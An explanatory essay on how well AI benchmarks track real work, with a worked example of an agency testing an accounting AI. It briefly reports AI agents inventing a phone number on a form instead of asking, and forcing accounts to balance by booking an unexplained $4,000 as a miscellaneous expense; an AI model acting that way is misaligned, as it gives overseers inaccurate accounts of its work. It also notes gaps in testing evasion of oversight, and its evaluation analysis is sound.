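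Buyers usually choose between models released within a few months of each other, and benchmark scores are probably less correlated among those models than among models released years apart. Epoch notes that METR's measurements run from a 2019 model to Claude Opus 4.5, and that almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Tuning can make close comparisons even less reliable. The model that ranked last on GDPval's public tasks ranked first on the held-out version.

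Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how much the ranking of models depends on the kind of work. They built sets of questions for all 2,087 detailed work activities in O\*NET, which span its 1,016 occupations. They found enough suitable questions in public chatbot conversations for 143 activities. To cover the full list, they had a language model write questions while playing workers with different jobs. Another language model compared each answer with one from OpenAI's o3-mini.

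The team reported results for ten models on a selection of these activities and on 43 of GDPval's occupations. Rankings were similar across activities. One model had a clear lead in 37 of the 143 activities with real questions, and in 35 of those 37 it was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. This fits a general factor, though a judge that favoured that model's style would produce the same pattern.

How the team obtained the questions may have affected the rankings more than which work the questions covered. Rankings from real and invented questions about the same 20 activities had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.86 for rankings from invented questions about two different sets of activities. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten models, but they suggest that adding occupations is not enough if a model writes all the questions in much the same way.

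The occupation scores also had an average correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. In most comparisons, they predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, though some differences were not statistically significant. Wan and colleagues estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's. A cheap test that ranks models fairly well is useful for a first selection. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better, because they require finished work and can involve tools and web searches.

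### How able a model is

A ranking doesn't show how much of a job any model can do. Suppose three models pass 60%, 70% and 80% of a benchmark's tasks, but users would accept their work only 5%, 10% and 15% of the time. The benchmark puts the models in the right order, but a manager who expected the best one to complete 80% of jobs would be badly wrong. Correlation doesn't depend on the level of scores, so halving every score on a test would leave its correlations with other measures unchanged.

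Adding more benchmarks of the same kind does not solve this problem. An ECI of 150 means only that a model is as capable as GPT-5 on the index's scale, and Epoch says that absolute values are meaningless on their own. Its website converts an ECI into expected benchmark scores, which are easier to interpret but do not show what share of a model's real work would be usable. *ORQA* (2026), which introduces a test of occupational knowledge, similarly cautions that a high score on an abstract test does not necessarily mean a model could help a mechanic, accountant or nurse.

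Most of the gaps in the table at the start of this section concern ability in this sense, so a general factor does little to explain them away.

### How fast ability grows

Measuring growth requires units of equal size, which a ranking does not provide. The online essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares two charts of the same period, one showing the ECI rising in a fairly straight line and the other showing METR's time horizons curving steeply upwards. By the essay's figures, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If every extra minute represented the same gain in ability, that one update would have brought more progress than everything before it.

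The charts look different because the ECI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. Both charts may rank the models correctly, but progress looks steady on the ECI chart and explosive on the time-horizon chart. Epoch describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But according to the essay, this depends on assuming the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. Another curve could fit the scores about as well and change the relative size of the gains.

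A bigger problem is that the benchmarks change along with the models. The ECI and METR's horizons both appear to speed up in 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Benchmark makers also released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning from then on. An index that adds such tests just as reasoning models arrive could show a larger jump than one with a constant mix. The essay suggests that METR's set has a similar flaw, because the leading models were moving from its very short tasks to longer ones that separate models more sharply. If so, the two measures share a distortion, and their agreement does not confirm either one.

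By the essay's own account, the evidence for this is far from conclusive, and reasoning models may well have caused a real acceleration. Recalculating the index with a fixed mix of test types would help separate the two explanations.

Zhu gives a more direct example from a price index for AI services. Removing benchmarks that showed signs of leakage barely changed the ranking of models, which had a 0.998 correlation with the original ranking. But it shifted the index's yearly rate of change by 0.49 log points, or a factor of about 1.6. The removal therefore matters for estimating the speed of progress, even though it can safely be ignored when choosing a model.

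### What effect AI will have

A model's effect depends on many things besides its ability. If two hospitals bought the same model but only one let it read patient records, it would save different amounts of time at each, even though its place in the general ranking is the same.

Wan and colleagues tried to estimate such savings for every task in O\*NET. A language model took the role of the worker, divided each task into steps and estimated how much time a chatbot could save on each step. In 46.6% of occupations, it predicted that a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half the tasks. The figure was 68.7% under an older method, which rates tasks against a list of AI's supposed abilities. The main obstacles to saving time included physical work, live interaction, privacy rules and software that the chatbot could not access.

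Of the tasks with predicted time savings of at least a quarter, 79.4% had little or no recorded use of Claude. Wan and colleagues interpret this as slow adoption, which is plausible, but people may also have been using other chatbots for these tasks. The predicted savings, which came from a simulated worker, may also have been too high, since nobody timed real workers on the tasks. A model's higher position on a general index would not show which explanation is right.

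### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Some targets do not rise with general capability at all, and for these even the ranking can be wrong. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in safety benchmarks. They calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then compared it with the models' safety test scores, adjusted so that higher always meant safer.

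| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

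Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. A company could train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and claim that its safety research had worked. Their results also depended heavily on the scoring method. Calibration is the degree to which a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across models, largely because it also rewards correct answers. Another measure, which isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 0.20.

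A safety gain can be real even when scores on the safety benchmark correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit whatever the cause. But the high correlation makes the score weak evidence of any special effort on safety. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since a test that produced random scores would also have one.

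The models in this study are now old, and their successors may behave differently, particularly on sycophancy. But the labelling problem has continued. Ren and colleagues found that one version of BBQ, the social-bias test, correlated with capability at 0.77, while another correlated negatively. Desai and colleagues' comparison of rankings suggests that BBQ accuracy still had this problem two years later.

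## How to choose a benchmark that tracks a consequential problem

A general capability index can help a buyer draw up a shortlist of models, but it doesn't show how much of a particular job any of them can do. For that, the buyer needs a test that resembles the job. The procedure below is for building such a test, but most of its steps can also be used to evaluate a published benchmark.

In a hypothetical case, a public agency's finance director wants to know whether AI can take over part of the work of the 12 people who handle its accounts. A vendor has shown her a system that scores 85% on a published set of accounting questions.

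### State the decision

"Can AI do accounts?" is too vague to test. The director therefore writes down what she has to decide, which is whether to buy a system that drafts the team's work while a supervisor checks every draft. Checking takes a third as long as doing the work by hand, and staff redo rejected drafts from scratch, so

share of hours saved = share of drafts accepted − 1/3.

The system costs as much as a fifth of the team's hours, so it pays for itself only if supervisors accept more than about 53% of drafts. She sets this figure before anyone runs a test, because afterwards it would be tempting to lower it to fit the result. The figure depends on the plan, and if nobody were going to check the drafts, even 90% might be too low.

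In *ECBD*, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) adapt a method from educational testing that also puts this step first. They ask what kind of system will take the test, who will use the results and how those people should interpret them. They warn that without clear answers, benchmark makers risk choosing whatever is convenient or customary. The rest of their method covers the abilities to measure, the pool of test items, the instructions each model receives, the selection of items from the pool, and the scoring. For each, the makers must describe their choice, justify it and support it with evidence.

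Benchmark makers can work through this using a worksheet of 20 questions. When Liu and colleagues applied it to three well-known benchmarks, they found many design choices that the makers had not justified. The worksheet exposes assumptions, but it takes time and expertise to complete, and answering every question doesn't guarantee that a benchmark maker is right.

A common mistake at this stage is to borrow a test made for another purpose. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) separates three purposes: developers check that a new version of a model hasn't become worse, users compare models, and researchers ask how far the field has advanced. A developer can learn a lot from a sudden 20-point drop even if the score itself means little, but the director needs a meaningful score because she will compare it with 53%.

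### List the work

Job titles and broad abilities describe a target problem poorly. "Accounting" covers a lot of work that this team never does, and "numerical reasoning" could describe part of almost any job. The agency instead uses timesheets and interviews to find out what the 12 people do. O\*NET would be a reasonable starting point, but it omits some of the duties that workers report.

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na et al., 2026) proposes a one-page record for describing a knowledge-work test. It has four fields: the activity the test represents, the setting in which the AI works, the product it must leave for the next person, and the part of that product that is scored. For the first field, the paper groups O\*NET's task statements into 18 activities, such as analysis, record-keeping and advising. Naming the activity is more precise than giving a job title, because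 the same table of figures might be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit, and the two have different standards.

The record is short enough for a busy office to use, and it lets people compare very different tests. But its labels are coarse, and nobody has yet checked whether benchmark makers who fill it in build better tests.

In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues also recommend stating what a test leaves out and measuring each part of the work separately. The agency leaves out payroll and contract negotiations, which the director has no plans to automate, and divides the rest into four kinds of work.

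### Sample by importance

The director wants to save hours, so the agency divides 200 test tasks among the four kinds of work in proportion to the hours each kind takes.

| Kind of work | Share of the team's hours | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices with orders and preparing payments | 40% | 80 |
| Settling disputed invoices with suppliers and other departments | 30% | 60 |
| Reconciling the ledger with bank statements | 20% | 40 |
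| Writing reports and answering auditors' questions | 10% | 20 |

Invoice matching and reconciliation are the easiest to test, because the agency's records contain the right answers. Testing only these two would be much cheaper but would leave out 40% of the team's hours. The agency picks last year's cases at random within each kind of work, so that nobody can favour the tidy ones. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling even in part.

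Weighting tasks by the hours they take gives too little weight to rare, expensive mistakes. Fraudsters sometimes pose as suppliers and ask an agency to send payments to a new bank account. These requests take so little time that a sample of 200 tasks might include only one or two, yet a single error could cost more than the system saves. The agency therefore collects 50 fraudulent requests as a separate test. Even if the AI caught all 50, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests would take about 3,000 cases without a failure. The agency doesn't have that many, so it decides to leave this work to people whatever the score.

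An organisation without a stock of past cases could have a model write the tasks. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) began with 2,058 core O\*NET tasks in business and finance, computing, and management. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which of them it could test remotely with only text and data, without tools such as a spreadsheet program or web browser. That left 149 tasks, or about 7%. For each one, a model wrote an exam with instructions, fictional materials, an answer key and a program to mark the answers. Each exam had to pass several automatic checks, including one that the answer key earned full marks. Of Claude's exams, 83% passed, compared with 16% of those by OpenAI's o3.

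This method is cheap and easy to repeat, and it starts from a systematic list of work instead of whatever data is available. But it keeps only the tasks that are easy to test, and at this agency it would exclude everything that requires the accounting software. Individual scores can also be hard to interpret. The models averaged 98.1% on helping with annual budgets and 12.9% on calculating revenue and expenses. The difference may show that they are better at discussing finance than at doing the calculations, as del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler suggest, but a faulty exam could also produce a very low score.

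The choice of exam writer may matter too. On 13 tasks, o3 averaged 43% on exams it had written, while Claude and Gemini averaged 26% and 21% on the same exams.

### Keep the conditions that make the work hard

A clerk handling a disputed invoice has to notice that a delivery note is missing, work out who might have it and decide whether to hold the payment in the meantime. The quickest test to prepare, which puts the relevant documents in a folder and asks for a decision, removes most of this work. The agency therefore gives the AI a copy of the shared mailbox, the accounting software and the same spending limits as a clerk. It also has a retired employee play the supplier or colleague who answers the AI's questions, although she can only guess how a real supplier would behave.

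A benchmark should avoid difficulties that come only from the test. Bean and colleagues warn that strict answer formats can lower scores for reasons unrelated to the ability being measured. For example, the generated exams required answers in a set structure, which the four models from 2024 failed to produce about 34% of the time, compared with about 5% for those from 2025. Average scores rose from 40.5% to 66.5%. If invalid answers counted as zero, as the published medians suggest, the average among valid answers rose only from about 62% to 70%. Most of the apparent progress would then come from models returning answers in the required structure.

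That is still progress of a kind, since GPT-4o often explained how to do an exam instead of doing it, which would be no use from a clerk. A practical rule is to keep a difficulty in the test if staff would meet it in the job. The agency's accounting software rejects badly formatted dates, so the test should too. Nobody in the office has to write answers in a programmer's data format, so the test should accept ordinary text.

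### Follow a few long tasks closely

Closing the books at the end of a month takes the team a week, so a set of 200 short tasks can't include it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends studying such work through one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. The evaluators read the agent's logs closely instead of relying on an average score.

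In the first trial, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of login details it already had. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

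According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. A test that checked only whether Apple published the app would have missed both problems. A standard benchmark could also have wrongly failed the agent because of a security prompt that only a person may answer.

A single successful trial is weak evidence of reliability, because it is statistically compatible with any true success rate from about 3% to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials cannot rank models and are hard to repeat. They can also be expensive. An Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues recommend stating in advance what a success would show, doing a dry run, monitoring the agent as it works,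 recording every intervention, publishing the logs and reporting the cost.

The agency has the AI close the books for one past month, and an accountant reads the log. The accounts balance, but only because the AI entered an unexplained difference of $4,000 as a miscellaneous expense. The agency cannot tell from one attempt how often this would happen, but it now knows to check for such entries when marking the other tasks.

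### Mark the work as its user would

A program could mark most of the invoice tasks by comparing the amount and account code with last year's records. But supervisors also want evidence that the goods arrived and a note explaining any discrepancy, because an auditor may ask about the payment two years later.

Hua and colleagues found this kind of omission in APEX-SWE, Mercor's benchmark of software engineering work. In one task, the AI writes a program that copies a list of users from a file to online storage. Six tests check that the program runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the copied users with the originals. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty programs. One uploaded invented users, another uploaded only the first user, and the third uploaded scrambled email addresses. All three passed every test, although one extra check would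 have caught them.

They then read the test code for all 25 public tasks of this type and found 13 in which an answer could alter the source data and still pass. They ran faulty programs to confirm this for only two of the tasks, and they did not examine how often real models make such errors. The audit shows that the tests can miss serious mistakes, but not how much this has inflated scores.

They also offer a rule for handling unchecked requirements. If the task's instructions or the benchmark's own claims mention the requirement, the score omits something it should cover, and the makers should add a check or claim less. If the requirement comes only from the wider job, the score is still valid for what the makers claim, but readers should not extend it to that part of the job. The agency asks the AI for an explanatory note, so its markers have to check the note. It doesn't ask the AI to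 file the paperwork in the archive, so the score will not show whether the AI can do that.

Two supervisors first mark the same 40 answers separately to measure how often they agree. The agency also mixes in work by its own staff without telling them whose it is. If supervisors rejected a third of the staff's work too, as METR's maintainers did with human patches, the standard for AI would be too strict.

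The AI passes 120 of the 200 tasks, or 60%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 points either way. The system would therefore save about 27% of the team's hours, with a plausible range of 20% to 34%, and it costs 20%. On invoice matching and reconciliation alone, the AI passes 77% of tasks, so the cheaper test would have predicted a saving of 43%. The vendor's 85% would have implied 52%.

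Testing 800 tasks would halve the margin of error, but it would not correct for differences between the test and the job, because the margin covers only chance variation in which tasks the agency drew.

### Check the scores against accepted work

On these results, the director would buy the system for all four kinds of work. But the agency first runs a four-week pilot. The AI drafts 400 live cases in the same proportions as the test, and supervisors accept or reject each draft before anything leaves the office.

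| Kind of work | Passed in the test | Accepted in the pilot | Effect on the team's total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices | 85% | 80% | 18.7% saved |
| Settling disputes | 30% | 10% | 7.0% lost |
| Reconciling accounts | 60% | 60% | 5.3% saved |
| Reports and auditors' questions | 50% | 30% | 0.3% lost |
| All four | 60% | 50% | 16.7% saved |

Giving the system all four kinds of work would save less than the system costs. Giving it only invoice matching and reconciliation would save 24%, with a margin of about 3 points, because supervisors would no longer check drafts they usually reject. The director buys the system for those two tasks and leaves the rest to her staff.

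The test was still useful because it put the four kinds of work in the right order, and its 30% score for disputes was already slightly below the break-even point of one third. But its scores for both disputes and reports were 20 points too high. For disputes, this was mainly because the retired employee had answered every question promptly, while real suppliers replied late or not at all. The agency can now use the test to screen new models for invoice matching, but it would need another pilot before trusting a better score on disputes. Because the pilot included only one model, the agency also cannot tell whether a model with a higher test score would produce more acceptable work.

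A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence. The agency could randomly assign cases to staff with or without the system, then compare the hours they take and the errors found. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such trials can repeat a benchmark's mistake by using an outcome that is easy to score but doesn't answer the real question. For example, if the agency measured only speed, it would count a supervisor approving drafts without reading them as a success.

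Some outcomes become known too late to help evaluate a model. Auditors may not find a wrongly approved payment for 18 months, by which time the vendor will have replaced the model. The agency can partly get around this by testing the AI on three-year-old invoices that auditors have already reviewed. Procedures may have changed since then, though, and the auditors probably missed some errors.

Old cases don't help with harms that have never happened or that nobody could ethically reproduce, such as a biological attack. For these harms, an evaluator can test only earlier stages, as the laboratory trial with novices did, and should state which later stages remain untested.

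### Keep some tasks private

The agency gives vendors 20 additional tasks for setting up their systems and keeps the 200 private. Keeping tasks private is hard because every test sends them to a model that usually runs on someone else's computers. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, turned off data collection for most of the models but sent its private questions to three through a subscription that did not offer this control. A buyer should therefore agree with the provider on what data it may keep before running a test.

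Outsiders also cannot check private tasks. *IBIB* (2026), a business benchmark by employees of a company that sells AI systems, describes its private collection as "unfalsifiable by the reader".

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, recommend keeping current tasks secret but publishing how the makers chose and checked them, what qualifications the evaluators had, and how close the test is to saturation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives similar advice and adds that evaluators should report uncertainty and the exact configuration they tested. These disclosures don't fully solve the problem, because a well-documented benchmark can still contain bad questions. An outside auditor could inspect the private tasks, and the owner could publish them after retiring them.

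### Decide in advance when to revise or retire the test

Esposito and Zhang describe how a test wears out with a simple model. The information that a task gives about the leading AI systems is

φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure),

where φ is highest when the task's difficulty matches the systems' capability. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers have seen the task or trained for it. As models improve, the makers have to write harder tasks, which fewer experts are able to do.

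As evidence that such experts are scarce, Esposito and Zhang use pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. People on the easiest quarter of tasks and people on the most difficult quarter both earned more per hour than in their main jobs, but the extra pay was about 28 percentage points higher for those on the most difficult tasks. The figure is plausible, but it comes from a single company that benefits from demand for expert labour.

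This model applies to tests that rank the leading systems. El Filali and Bedar repeat a rule of thumb for such tests from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, that the best models should initially score between 0.1% and 10%, and that a benchmark on which they already score 80% is no longer useful. The director should ignore this advice. She would need to know if an AI passed 95% of ordinary invoice tasks, whereas a test made up of extremely difficult invoices would reveal little about the ones her team receives. Her test stops being useful only when its result can no longer change a decision.

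The agency writes down its rules for maintaining the test before first using it. It will replace a quarter of the tasks each year and keep the rest, so that it can compare new scores with old ones. If it finds a faulty answer key, it will correct every affected score. It will run another pilot whenever the vendor changes the model, and rebuild the test if the accounting software or the spending rules change. Without such rules, a test's owner could retire it when the results became inconvenient.

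### What realism costs

Suppose each of the 200 tasks takes two hours to prepare and each answer takes half an hour to mark. The agency then spends 400 hours preparing the tasks and 100 hours marking each model's answers. The pilot takes another 200 hours, so testing one model takes 700 hours in total. A test that a program can mark costs almost nothing beyond the fees for using the models, which came to $246 for the 11 systems in *IBIB*.

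The expense is justified here. The 12 employees work about 20,000 hours a year between them, and the pilot led the director to a plan that saves about 7% more of those hours than handing over everything would, or nearly 1,500 hours a year. For an agency with one accounts clerk, the same improvement would save less than 150 hours a year, so doing all this alone would make little sense.

An agency can limit the cost by using cheap published benchmarks to narrow ten models to two or three, running the private test on those, and piloting only the best one. The published benchmarks could eliminate a model that would have done well in the office, so the first cut should be generous. Small agencies with similar work could also share a test, but somebody would have to pay for it and maintain it.

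### Who should pay for and own the tests

A shared test is a public good, since one agency can use its results without leaving less for others. Esposito and Zhang's model shows why the market would provide too few such tests. A company receives only part of the value that its test creates, so it stops investing too early. Suppose a test costs $400,000 to make and would save public agencies $1 million, but its maker could collect only 20% of the savings. The maker would lose $200,000, so no company would build the test for profit, even though the savings would exceed the cost by $600,000.

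Companies do build tests when they can benefit in other ways, but those benefits can bias their choice of tasks. A developer that owns a benchmark can favour tasks its models do well, while Mercor and other sellers of training data have an incentive to favour tasks that models do badly. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a talk in which Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised companies for writing their own tests and grading themselves.

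Independent benchmark owners may also depend on developers for money. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) points out that Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath only after OpenAI had announced its score. Readers needed to know about the funding when they first saw the score.

Developers can still help create and check benchmarks, because they have money, technical staff and early access to models. OpenAI paid for expert work on GDPval that few universities could afford, and later published damaging audits of two coding benchmarks it had recommended. A developer's conflict of interest is a reason to check its benchmark more carefully, but doesn't show that the benchmark is bad.

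One proposal is to keep developers' funding but tie it less closely to particular results. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, started by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, because philanthropic support is unpredictable and too small. An evaluator would depend less on any single developer, but the industry could still steer money away from embarrassing questions unless outsiders decided who received it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes minimum conditions that third-party evaluators have proposed for their own independence, covering access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict.

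Governments could also provide money and expertise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together nine countries and the European Union to develop shared approaches to evaluation, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Public bodies don't sell models or training data, but a government may want its own country's companies to look good, and procurement can be too slow when models change every few months.

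A national audit office would be a sensible owner for a benchmark of accounts work. It already knows which mistakes matter, sees the books of many agencies and has no product to sell. Agencies could supply past cases and pay for the test in proportion to their size. Vendors could pay a fixed entry fee, whatever their score. The audit office would hold the tasks, and supervisors from the agencies would set the marking standard.

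Public money matters most for problems that no buyer has a commercial reason to test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The analysis excludes private tests by companies and government institutes. But an agency buying an invoice system is unlikely to pay for public tests of these abilities, and a developer that pays for them has an interest in reassuring results.
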